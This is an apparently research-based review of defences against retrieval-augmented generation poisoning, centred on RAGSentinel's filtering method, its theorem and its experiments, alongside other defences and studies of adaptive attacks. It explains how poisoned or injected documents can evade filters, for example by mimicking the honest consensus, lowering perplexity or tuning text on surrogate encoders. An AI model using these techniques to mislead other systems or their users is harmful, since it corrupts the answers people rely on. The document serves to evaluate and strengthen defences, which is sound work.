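Most of the numbers barely change, whichever document the encoder reads. For each position, or dimension, in the list, RAGSentinel finds the largest change that any document causes. It keeps the dimension only if this change is at least the median of the largest changes across all dimensions plus their median absolute deviation (MAD), a measure of how far values typically lie from their median. In three worked examples in the paper, this left between 189 and 318 dimensions.

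RAGSentinel then clips unusually long shifts. If bᵢ is the length of shift i, the limit is

B = median(b) + MAD(b)

and any longer shift shrinks to length B without changing direction.

Documents fetched for the same question tend to push the encoder in a common direction because they share a topic. RAGSentinel removes this common part by subtracting the average of the k clipped shifts from each one:

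zᵢ = clipped δᵢ − average of all the clipped shifts

The result, zᵢ, is the document's residual. Suppose there are five documents and two dimensions, and clipping changes nothing. Four honest documents cause shifts of (10, 1), (10, 2), (10, 1) and (10, 2), and a poisoned one causes a shift of (10, −6). All five shifts point in roughly the same direction. Their average is (10, 0), so the residuals are (0, 1), (0, 2), (0, 1), (0, 2) and (0, −6), and the poisoned document's residual points the opposite way from the others.

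Next, RAGSentinel finds the geometric median c, the point with the smallest total distance to all the residuals. In the example it is (0, 1). An average moves as far as an outlier drags it, but the geometric median stays near the majority. Each document gets two distances and a score that combines them:

anchor distance = 1 − cos(zᵢ, c)

local distance = average of 1 − cos(zᵢ, zⱼ) over the m nearest documents j

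dᵢ = (1 − λ) × anchor distance + λ × local distance

With ten documents, m is 4. The weight λ lies between 0 and 1 and gives more influence to whichever distance varies more across the documents. In the example, the honest documents score 0 and the poisoned one scores 2, the maximum.

The last step filters by score. With ten documents, R is the fifth-lowest score, and RAGSentinel widens it to an adaptive radius:

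radius = (1 + 1 / (1 + σ)) × R, where σ = MAD(d) / median(d)

RAGSentinel drops the documents outside this radius and passes the answering model the five lowest-scoring documents that remain. By these formulas, the radius makes no difference to the answer, because it is never smaller than R. At least five documents therefore always remain, and the model receives the five with the lowest scores overall.

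Quan and colleagues report a false positive rate of 1% to 6%, but this counts only the honest documents outside the radius. The answering model loses half of its documents on every question, and when there is no attack, all the lost documents are honest.

### Results with one poisoned document

Quan and colleagues tested RAGSentinel on 100 questions each from Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO, with one poisoned document among ten. The answering models were Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, all small open models from 2024 or earlier. The attacks were PoisonedRAG, prompt injection and Adversarial Decoding, which generates fluent text to serve an attacker's aim. Across all 27 combinations of dataset, model and attack, the attack success rate (ASR) ranged from 3% to 11% with RAGSentinel and from 24% to 65% without a defence.

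The table shows results for Llama and PoisonedRAG. Each cell gives accuracy without an attack, accuracy under attack, and ASR.

| System | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 78% / 56% / 38% | 76% / 43% / 51% | 86% / 60% / 32% |
| InstructRAG | 86% / 66% / 31% | 79% / 51% / 43% | 87% / 73% / 24% |
| Astute RAG | 80% / 71% / 14% | 71% / 69% / 19% | 87% / 82% / 14% |
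| TrustRAG | 81% / 80% / 9% | 71% / 67% / 19% | 89% / 89% / 8% |
| RobustRAG | 67% / 68% / 6% | 55% / 64% / 23% | 79% / 80% / 6% |
| CrAM | 75% / 64% / 29% | 76% / 61% / 38% | 84% / 70% / 25% |
| RAGSentinel | 71% / 68% / 3% | 61% / 60% / 6% | 72% / 71% / 5% |

RAGSentinel had the lowest ASR on all three datasets, though with 100 questions, a gap of three points could be chance. It also reduced accuracy when there was no attack, by 7 points on Natural Questions, 15 on HotpotQA and 14 on MS-MARCO. The loss was smaller with the other two models, at most 5 points with Mistral and 6 with Qwen.

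On MS-MARCO under attack, TrustRAG gave 18 more correct answers per hundred than RAGSentinel and only three more of the attacker's answers, so most operators would probably prefer it. But TrustRAG relies on the answering model's existing knowledge, which helps on old datasets like these, while RAGSentinel's scores don't depend on that knowledge. A test on recent or invented events would show this advantage better, but Quan and colleagues don't report one.

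Discarding half the documents may also have contributed to the low ASR. A filter that kept five of the ten documents at random would remove the only poisoned one half the time. That alone might reduce an ASR of 38% to about 20%, so the scoring probably accounts for the rest of the fall to 3%. The paper doesn't compare RAGSentinel with a random filter.

Besides the filter, the instructions to the answering model may have helped. RAGSentinel's final prompt includes a warning that the documents may contain noise and an instruction not to repeat claims that are isolated or conflict with reliable knowledge. That instruction also encourages the model to use its parametric knowledge. Quan and colleagues don't specify whether the undefended system got the same warning.

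RAGSentinel takes fairly little compute to run. For ten documents, it needs eleven passes through the encoder and one call to the answering model. Answering a question took between 0.85 and 1.16 seconds with RAGSentinel, compared with about half a second with no defence. RobustRAG took about three times as long as RAGSentinel.

### CrAM and its credibility scores

Comparing RAGSentinel with *CrAM* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) needs some care, because *CrAM* relies on another source for each document's credibility score. It rescales the scores so that the least credible document gets 0 and the most credible gets 1, then multiplies the model's attention to each document by its rescaled score.

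CrAM does this only in the attention heads that contribute most to wrong answers. To find them, Deng and colleagues take practice questions with one misleading document each, suppress that document in one head at a time, and measure how far the probability of the wrong answer falls. With Llama 3 8B on Natural Questions, applying the scores only to the selected heads gave an accuracy of 36.9%, compared with 22.4% for every head.

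CrAM reached 36.9% accuracy with perfect scores, given four genuine passages and one false one. With scores from GPT-3.5 it reached 30.7%, and with no defence the accuracy was 16.0%. Ordinary RAG reached 33.1% without the false passage. CrAM can therefore work well, but how well depends on the quality of its scores.

Quan and colleagues class CrAM as a consistency check, although it doesn't compare documents with each other. They don't specify which credibility scores they gave it, so its high ASR in their table may reflect poor credibility scores more than a weakness in the method.

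### When poisoned documents approach half

RAGSentinel assumes that fewer than half of the documents are poisoned, but its protection weakens well before that point. The table shows averages over the three datasets for PoisonedRAG texts among ten documents.

| Poisoned documents | Accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 6% |
| 2 | 61% | 12% |
| 3 | 53% | 22% |
| 4 | 44% | 36% |

With five poisoned documents, half of the set, accuracy on Natural Questions fell to 31%.

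The local distance helps explain the decline. It compares each document with its four nearest neighbours, and poisoned documents that contain the same false claim are likely to be neighbours. A lone poisoned document has four clean neighbours, but if there are four poisoned documents, each can have three poisoned neighbours and only one clean one. Poisoned documents of different kinds should reduce each other's local distance less. When Quan and colleagues combined one document from each of two attacks, the average ASR with Mistral was about 7%, compared with 12% for two PoisonedRAG texts.

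*GuardRAG* describes a defence that uses similar geometry in the opposite way. In 896 of 900 cases, poisoned documents were closer to each other than to honest ones. GuardRAG therefore divides the documents into clusters and removes the one with the highest value of

relevance to the question × log(cluster size + 1) / spread within the cluster

With five PoisonedRAG texts per question and ten candidate documents, its average attack success rate (ASR) over six models was 0.8% on Natural Questions, 4.0% on HotpotQA and 8.0% on MS-MARCO. But GuardRAG removes only clusters of at least three documents, so it can remove a lone poisoned document only if that document is clustered with clean ones.

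RAGSentinel treats a tight group of documents as safe when the group forms the majority, while GuardRAG treats a tight group as a likely attack. An operator choosing between them would need some idea of how many documents an attacker is likely to plant.

### What the theorem requires

Quan and colleagues prove that RAGSentinel keeps only honest documents if fewer than half of the documents are poisoned, the honest residuals lie close together, and every poisoned residual points in a clearly different direction from every honest one.

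The proof needs the honest residuals to have a clear common direction. Let k be the number of documents, k' the number of poisoned ones, μ the average of the honest residuals, and Δ the greatest distance between any two honest residuals. One condition amounts to

length of μ > k / (k − 2k') × Δ

With one poisoned document among ten, the length of μ must be more than 10/8 = 1.25 times Δ.

This is harder to meet than it looks, because subtracting the average makes all the residuals add up to zero. The nine honest residuals must therefore add up to the exact opposite of the poisoned one, and their average is one ninth as long as the poisoned residual. The condition becomes

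length of the poisoned residual > 9 × 1.25 × Δ = 11.25 × Δ

So the poisoned document's distance from the origin must be more than eleven times the largest distance between any two clean documents.

Clipping makes this harder, because it limits how far any document can stand out. The poisoned residual equals 0.9 times the difference between the clipped poisoned shift and the average clipped honest shift. Neither can be longer than B, so the residual can't be longer than 0.9 × 2B = 1.8B. The honest residuals must then satisfy

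Δ < 1.8B / 11.25 = 0.16B

For two shifts of length B, that is an angle of about nine degrees. Nine web pages, some of them irrelevant, would all have to shift the encoder's hidden states in almost the same way.

This limit assumes that the poisoned document pushes the encoder in exactly the opposite direction from the honest ones. If it pushed at a right angle to them, the limit would tighten to about 0.11B. RAGSentinel subtracts the average because all the documents are supposed to share a topic direction, so the true angle is probably smaller than a right angle and the limit below 0.11B.

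The remaining conditions are stricter. Suppose the score used only the anchor distance, which had about 80% of the weight in the paper's worked examples. Then the proof guarantees that poisoned documents score higher than honest ones only if its upper bound on the honest anchor distances is below ½. For that, μ must be more than five times as long as the first condition requires, which raises the 11.25 to 56.25 and lowers the 0.16B to 0.032B.

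RAGSentinel removed most poisoned documents in the experiments, but the theorem probably doesn't explain why. Quan and colleagues report no measurements of Δ or the other quantities, so it isn't clear that any of their test questions met the theorem's conditions. The first condition also gives the same limit, 0.16B, for one poisoned document and for four, but the measured ASR rose from 6% with one to 36% with four.

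RAGSentinel also offers a weaker kind of guarantee than RobustRAG's certificate, which holds whatever the attacker writes. RAGSentinel's guarantee holds only if the poisoned text, which the attacker chooses, produces a residual far from those of the unpoisoned texts.

The formulas also raise a problem for questions with no attacker. The ten residuals sum to zero, so if all ten documents are honest, the honest residuals always cancel exactly. Quan and colleagues treat this as a degenerate case and exclude it by assumption. The geometric median may still have a direction, but only because the residuals happen to be scattered unevenly. RAGSentinel uses that direction to decide which half of the documents to discard, which may explain some of the lost accuracy.

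*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a related defence that relies on most combinations of documents being free of poison. It turns every combination of n documents into a vector, looks for the smallest ball that contains more than half of these vectors, and uses the combination at its centre. With ten documents and n = 2, there are 45 pairs. If two documents are poisoned, 28 pairs contain no poisoned document, which is a majority, but if three are poisoned, only 21 do.

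Tan and colleagues prove a limit on how far poison can move the resulting vector. A small movement can still be enough to change an answer, since replacing one date with another may barely affect a text's vector. They also show that the ball's centre stays with the honest documents, assuming some separation between honest and poisoned text.

### What the score measures

Some scores in Quan and colleagues' worked examples are higher than their formulas allow. Since a cosine is never below −1, neither distance can exceed 2, and neither can their weighted average. Yet the poisoned documents in the first example score 3.958 and 3.922, and the other two examples also contain scores above 2. The software may rescale the distances, which wouldn't affect the ranking, or it may calculate something different from what the paper describes.

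The component tests raise the same doubt. In one, Quan and colleagues replaced the geometric median with an ordinary average, and the mean ASR over three datasets and three attacks rose from about 6% to 11%. By the formulas, the average of the residuals is exactly zero, so it has no direction to compare a document with. If the test followed the formulas, the local distance must have provided nearly all the protection, and the anchor lowers ASR by only about five points.

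In another test, a fixed radius raised the average ASR to about 10%. The radius shouldn't affect the result unless the fixed radius was so small that fewer than five documents remained.

The examples also cast doubt on whether a low score means that a document is reliable. One question asks which station broadcast a television episode called "Marry Me a Little, Marry Me a Little More". The document with the lowest score, which was therefore passed to the answering model first, described an educational video about teenage love. The third example asks when people can withdraw money from a retirement account. Two unpoisoned pages that listed questions without giving the age scored 1.954 and 1.919, higher than one of the poisoned documents, which scored 1.838.

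A small encoder usually can't distinguish true unfamiliar claims from false ones. If four pages give 1887 as the year a station opened and a fifth gives 1931, the encoder may represent the fifth differently because it disagrees with the others, whether or not it is correct. RAGSentinel can therefore discard a correct report naming a company's new chief executive because older pages still name the previous one.

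A poisoned document may also stand out for reasons unrelated to its claim, such as its style or the way it repeats the question. Kumar and Sahaym found that another filter depended heavily on a single surface cue in the PoisonedRAG texts. A useful control would plant true documents written the same way as the poisoned ones. If RAGSentinel removed those too, it would be detecting the writing rather than the falsehood. Quan and colleagues don't report such a test. Their results for three attacks with different kinds of text make it less likely that one shared cue explains everything, but they don't rule out several different cues.

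### Choosing the best of 50 drafts

Quan and colleagues tested three attacks in which the attacker knows how RAGSentinel works. For each question, the attacker starts with 50 PoisonedRAG drafts, runs them through a copy of RAGSentinel's first steps and plants one. In anchor mimicry, the attacker picks the draft whose residual points closest to the direction of the honest consensus. In norm boundary, it is the draft with the longest shift that clipping won't shorten. In subspace camouflage, it is the draft whose shift lies mostly in the dimensions that RAGSentinel ignores.

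The table shows the ASR against RAGSentinel with Mistral 7B.

| Planted text | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PoisonedRAG | 4% | 9% | 5% |
| Anchor mimicry | 5% | 11% | 7% |
| Norm boundary | 3% | 11% | 11% |
| Subspace camouflage | 6% | 8% | 7% |

These increases are small, and some could be due to chance. Quan and colleagues conclude that RAGSentinel was the strongest defence in every setting, but on MS-MARCO, RobustRAG had an ASR of 3% to 4% against the same texts and was also more accurate.

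Quan and colleagues assume that the attacker can't query the surrogate encoder and doesn't know which one the defender uses. But in this test the attacker's copy runs on BGE-M3, which is also RAGSentinel's default. Unless the defender used a different encoder, which the paper doesn't mention, the attacker scored drafts with the same model that RAGSentinel used to check them. That would be more access than the threat model allows, which makes the low ASR more impressive.

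The attacker was weak in other ways. It could only pick among 50 drafts written beforehand, and never revised one in response to its score. The drafts may also all share whatever makes them outliers, as in the earlier 50-draft example. The attacker selected for one part of the filter at a time, although someone with a copy of the whole procedure could have compared the drafts by their final score.

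Selecting drafts with the encoder is still a more direct test than the one in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, in which GPT-4 paraphrased the poisoned texts or people rewrote them. But neither test included a search for new wording that the encoder would place among the legitimate documents. Choudhary and colleagues ran a search of this kind against AV Filter, which also uses a model's internals, and some of their texts passed the filter.

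The claim that rewriting "cannot erase" the trace therefore goes well beyond the evidence. The attacker can't change the encoder's weights, but the encoder's state also depends on its input, which the attacker writes. Experiments would have to show whether some wording both misleads the answering model and produces an ordinary encoder state. Quan and colleagues are more careful in a remark on their theorem, which says that their assumption "does not claim that every factually wrong document must be separated" from the honest ones. An attacker needs only one false document that leaves no usable trace, and the assumption doesn't rule out such documents.

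### Whether the encoder can stay secret

In RAGSentinel's threat model, the attacker cannot access the encoder, and Quan and colleagues call direct query access to it an open problem. Kerckhoffs's principle rules out relying on a secret method but allows a secret key, so the defense's security depends largely on whether the choice of encoder can serve as that key.

A public encoder makes a poor secret key because there are too few to choose from. If a defender picks one of a hundred well-known encoders, an attacker can download all hundred and look for a text that passes the check with most of them. Tan and colleagues assume that the attacker knows everything about the retriever, since many retrievers are public models, and the same reasoning applies to a surrogate encoder that anyone can download.

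Quan and colleagues tested RAGSentinel with four encoders, and on Natural Questions with PoisonedRAG texts the ASR was between 1% and 5% with all of them. The defender therefore doesn't have to find one special model. But the result also suggests that the encoders respond to similar features of the text, so a document written to pass the check with one may also pass with the others. Encoders are useful because they represent the same text in similar ways, so changing the encoder is unlike changing a cryptographic key, which gives an unrelated result.

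Keeping the encoder secret may still make an attack harder. A defender could train a private encoder or switch between several, and the attacker would have to write a text that works on models they can't examine. How much protection this gives depends on how often a text tuned to one encoder also passes the check with another, which Quan and colleagues don't measure. An attacker who can query the deployed system might also learn something without identifying the encoder.

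## What counts as a test against an adaptive attacker

Perplexity filtering worked against one kind of planted text and failed against the next. Perplexity measures how improbable a language model finds a text. For a text of n words, w₁ to wₙ, it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × sum of ln P(wᵢ | the words before wᵢ))

A document's perplexity is 10 if the model gives every word a probability of 1/10, and 1,000 if it gives every word a probability of 1/1,000. The filter removes documents whose perplexity is above a threshold.

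Some early attacks built their texts by automated search, swapping words or parts of words and keeping any change that served the attack's goal, such as matching the question more closely. The search did not favour readable text, so the results often contained gibberish, which has a very high perplexity.

Fluent false text doesn't have this weakness. A language model writes by choosing words it finds probable, so its output tends to have a low perplexity whether or not the claims are true. Genuine pages contain unusual names, typing errors and bits of tables, all of which raise their perplexity. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* includes a test of a perplexity filter on PoisonedRAG texts. On Natural Questions, the filter flagged 59% of the poisoned texts and 70% of the honest ones. On HotpotQA, it flagged 41% and 70%. Removing documents at random would have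 worked better. (With no attack, the filter flagged only about 20% of honest texts, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.)

### Planted documents that look more natural than genuine ones

Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, found a similar reversal with an attack called DEJA. The attacker plants one document that leads the model to give a vague, evasive answer instead of a false one, and can question the system and revise the document based on its replies. The table compares the perplexity of planted and genuine documents. The AUC is the probability that a random planted document has a higher perplexity than a random genuine one, so 0.5 means the filter does no better than chance. FiQA is a set of questions about finance.

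| Dataset | Mean perplexity, genuine | Mean perplexity, planted | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 29.0 | 12.2 | 0.548 |
| HotpotQA | 13.3 | 13.1 | 0.760 |
| FiQA | 20.1 | 11.4 | 0.197 |

On FiQA, the planted document looked more natural than the genuine one in about four out of five pairs. The filter did best on HotpotQA, but a threshold that caught most planted documents there would also have removed many genuine ones. The means are unreliable because a few genuine passages with extreme values can raise them a lot.

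A defender could reverse the filter for FiQA and remove the documents with the lowest perplexity. That would give an AUC of about 0.80, but it would penalise well-written genuine pages, and attackers could respond by writing less smoothly.

DEJA searched for documents that produced vague answers and did not factor in perplexity. The documents had low perplexity because a language model wrote them. If a filter fails against an attacker who isn't trying to avoid it, no stronger test is needed to show that the filter is inadequate.

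### Twelve defences retested

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, retested 12 defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, in which users get a model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse. The designers of most of these had reported attack success rates near zero, but they had usually tested against fixed collections of known attacks, or against general-purpose searches that weren't adapted to the defence.

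Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences, choosing for each one the attack methods they thought most likely to work. Their automated attacks repeatedly proposed a text, scored the result, kept the best attempts and revised them. The success rate was above 90% against most of the defences.

The table shows results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent encounters planted instructions while doing office tasks. The fixed attack is a standard text supplied with the benchmark. The last column gives the median number of attempts before the first success, excluding scenarios where the search never succeeded.

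| Defence | User tasks completed | ASR, fixed attack | ASR, search | Attempts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

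MELON and PIGuard both look perfect against the fixed attack. PIGuard, a trained detector, also resisted the search best, but the agent completed only about half as many tasks with it.

GPT-5 Mini is an even clearer example of how little a fixed attack can reveal. The fixed attack never succeeded against the undefended model, while the search succeeded in 75% of cases. Even a defence that did nothing would therefore have appeared to hold the fixed attack to a 0% success rate.

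Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. People and the automated search both attempted 29 of the scenarios. In each one, at least one person succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favours the people, since many of them tried each scenario and the search ran only once. Three people attempted all 29. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. Even so, people found working attacks in nine scenarios where the search found none, so a failed search is weak evidence that a defence is secure.

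### What carries over to false content

The general lesson about testing applies to RAG, but the rates above 90% are not estimates of how often false content would get past the defences in this report.

In AgentDojo, the planted text always reaches the agent, but a RAG attacker first has to get a document retrieved, often without knowing exactly how the user will word the question. The automated search could also try up to 800 times per scenario and learn from each attempt, whereas a RAG attacker often plants one document and never sees the answer.

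The attackers' goals differ too. An attacker who injects an instruction only needs the agent to carry it out, and the instruction can take many forms. A false answer has to conflict with the true one, which gives checks such as ReliabilityRAG something to detect. But false content doesn't need the commands that prompt injection detectors look for.

An attacker who gets no feedback from the target can still practise on another system. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues tuned DEJA documents on Llama 2 7B, where the documents produced vague answers 97% of the time. Unchanged, they succeeded 67% of the time on GPT-4.1 mini, 71% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 47% on Claude 3.5 Haiku. At least for this kind of attack, practising on an old open model was fairly good preparation for attacking newer commercial ones.

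### RAGuard and the paraphrase test

*Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* proposes a defence called RAGuard, which is unrelated to the RAGuard that leaves out one document at a time. This defence is meant to make perplexity filtering work by splitting each document in two. PoisonedRAG joins a part written for retrieval to a part containing the false claim, so the two halves may differ in perplexity more than those of an ordinary page.

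RAGuard fetches 15 documents instead of five and compares each with 1,000 random texts from the database. It removes a document if the difference in naturalness between its halves is among the most extreme 2.5% in either direction, or if its less natural half is among the worst 2.5%. It also removes documents that are unusually similar to the question. The model then receives up to five of the remaining documents.

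As described, the similarity test should remove almost all of the 15 documents. They are the closest matches among millions, so nearly all of them should be more similar to the question than 97.5% of random texts. Yet on its own, the test had a false positive rate of only 4.7% on Natural Questions, so the software probably does something different from its description. That makes it hard for outsiders to build a faithful copy to attack.

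The paper reports two adaptive attacks. In one, GPT-4 paraphrased the poisoned texts, and in the other, people rewrote them to resemble clean ones. The table shows the share of poisoned texts that RAGuard missed.

| Dataset | Original PoisonedRAG | Paraphrased by GPT-4 | Rewritten by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 3.8% | 4.8% | 1.7% |
| MS-MARCO | 7.6% | 6.7% | 0.8% |
| HotpotQA | 5.9% | 6.2% | 2.3% |

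The system answered at least 97% of questions correctly under both attacks. The paper also covers reworded versions of Natural Questions and MS-MARCO. On all five datasets, RAGuard caught the human rewrites more often than the originals. Real attackers who found that rewriting made detection more likely would plant the originals instead.

These figures show that RAGuard doesn't depend on the exact wording of PoisonedRAG and would probably catch an attacker who rewrites a text without checking the result. Neither test covered attackers who can check their drafts, because the writers were given no scores and couldn't tell whether a change helped. An attacker could measure perplexity as RAGuard does, with GPT-2, which anyone can download, and could estimate the thresholds for a database built from Wikipedia.

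### The same defences against informed attackers

*Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) compares attackers who ignore a defence with attackers who adapt to it. The paper studies prompt injection, mainly whether the retriever fetches the planted text at all. In 11 document collections, the retriever never fetched the injected instructions on their own. When the researchers added a few words tuned to the question and the retriever, it fetched the text nearly every time in most collections. The tuning cost as little as $0.21 per question.

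They then tried three simple defences. Rewording the user's question lowered the retrieval rate by less than ten points on most datasets, and attackers who had prepared for several wordings recovered the whole loss. Perplexity filtering looked more promising at first because the tuned words made the planted text stand out, but informed attackers brought the text's perplexity below that of genuine documents by making it more repetitive and therefore easier to predict. Hiding random words in each document did little even against attackers who had not adapted to it.

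Testing the perplexity filter against only the standard attacker would have led to the opposite conclusion from testing it against the informed attacker.

These tests measured only retrieval, not what the model did afterwards, and success rates for the two can differ widely. In a separate experiment with an email assistant based on GPT-4o, the retriever fetched the planted email every time, but the assistant ran the attacker's code in only 4% of trials. When several GPT-4o agents shared the work, the retriever again fetched the email every time, and the code ran in 72% of trials.

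The study also bears on whether keeping a defence's encoder secret helps, which the RAGSentinel experiments left open. Texts tuned to one of Alibaba's Qwen encoders usually worked on others in the same family, but OpenAI's encoder retrieved those tuned to a small Qwen model only 10% of the time. Texts tuned to OpenAI's encoder worked on the others 74% of the time on average. Secrecy may therefore help against attackers who tune their texts to the wrong encoder, though the study measured retrieval, which is a different task from passing a filter.

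### What a fair test needs

A fair test should state what the attacker knows and include an attacker who knows how the defence works. Against MELON with Llama 3.3 70B, the automated search succeeded 76% of the time with no information about the defence and 95% of the time with a full description of it. If the check uses public models, the test should also let attackers run it themselves, since real attackers could.

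They should then use that access to look for a text that passes the whole check and still misleads the model. The AV Filter researchers ran such a search, but the RAGSentinel researchers only chose among finished drafts. To show that a search isn't weak, researchers should also run it against a system it ought to beat, and report the unmodified attack's results on the same questions.

In RAG, it matters how many of the attempts touch the live system. Suppose researchers write ten texts per question, each with an independent 10% chance of working, and count the question as lost if any of them works. The attack success rate is then

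1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65

or 65%. But an attacker who must plant one text without feedback succeeds only 10% of the time. Both figures are correct, for different attackers. To measure the attacker without feedback, researchers should let the attacker practise on a copy with different surrounding documents, choose one text, and test that text once on the real system.

An attack should count as successful only if the system gives the attacker's answer, not just if a document is retrieved or passes a filter. Automated scores also need checking. One of Nasr and colleagues' attacks learned to score highly by repeating a phrase many times without defeating the defence, so the researchers checked their successful attacks by hand.

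Researchers should also report accuracy, both under attack and without one, because a single rate can mislead. In the DEJA experiments on FiQA, using Self-RAG raised the share of useful answers only from about 5% to 8%. The share of vague answers fell from 95% to 68%, while the share of replies that were refusals or close to useless rose from 0% to 24%.

A test should vary the number of planted documents from one to at least half of the retrieved set, because some defences are weakest against a single document and others against several.

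### Whether attackers really have unlimited resources

Defenders can object that tests like these assume an attacker with far more time and access than most people have. Someone who wants to promote a product may put up a page and do nothing more. A filter that stops that person is useful even if a research team could get past it. Nasr and colleagues agree that detectors can block unsophisticated attacks.

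They nevertheless give their own attackers ample computing power, because they want to know whether a defence can be broken, not how hard it is to break. In their view, a defence that a cluster of processors can break in a day isn't secure in the way good encryption is. That is a sensible standard for a claim of security, but an operator choosing between imperfect defences also needs to know how hard each one is to break.

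Their competition offers some evidence on how much more effort a defense demands of attackers. With one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11.1% of participants' submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it, but with one version of GPT-5 the rate didn't fall at all.

Such a change could matter more in RAG, where a failed attempt may leave a suspicious document in the database. If each attempt has a 2% chance of being noticed, an attacker who needs nine attempts has an 83% chance of finishing unnoticed (0.98^9), while one who needs 250 has about a 0.6% chance (0.98^250).

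This protection disappears if the attacker can make most of the attempts on a private copy. The attacker then mainly needs computing time. DEJA took about two and a half minutes per question on Natural Questions, while the search against AV Filter took hours. Others can also reuse a method once it has been published. Because the effort varies so much, testers should report the success rate at several levels of effort, such as one attempt, 50 attempts and a day of computing, and count attempts on the live system separately from those on a private copy.
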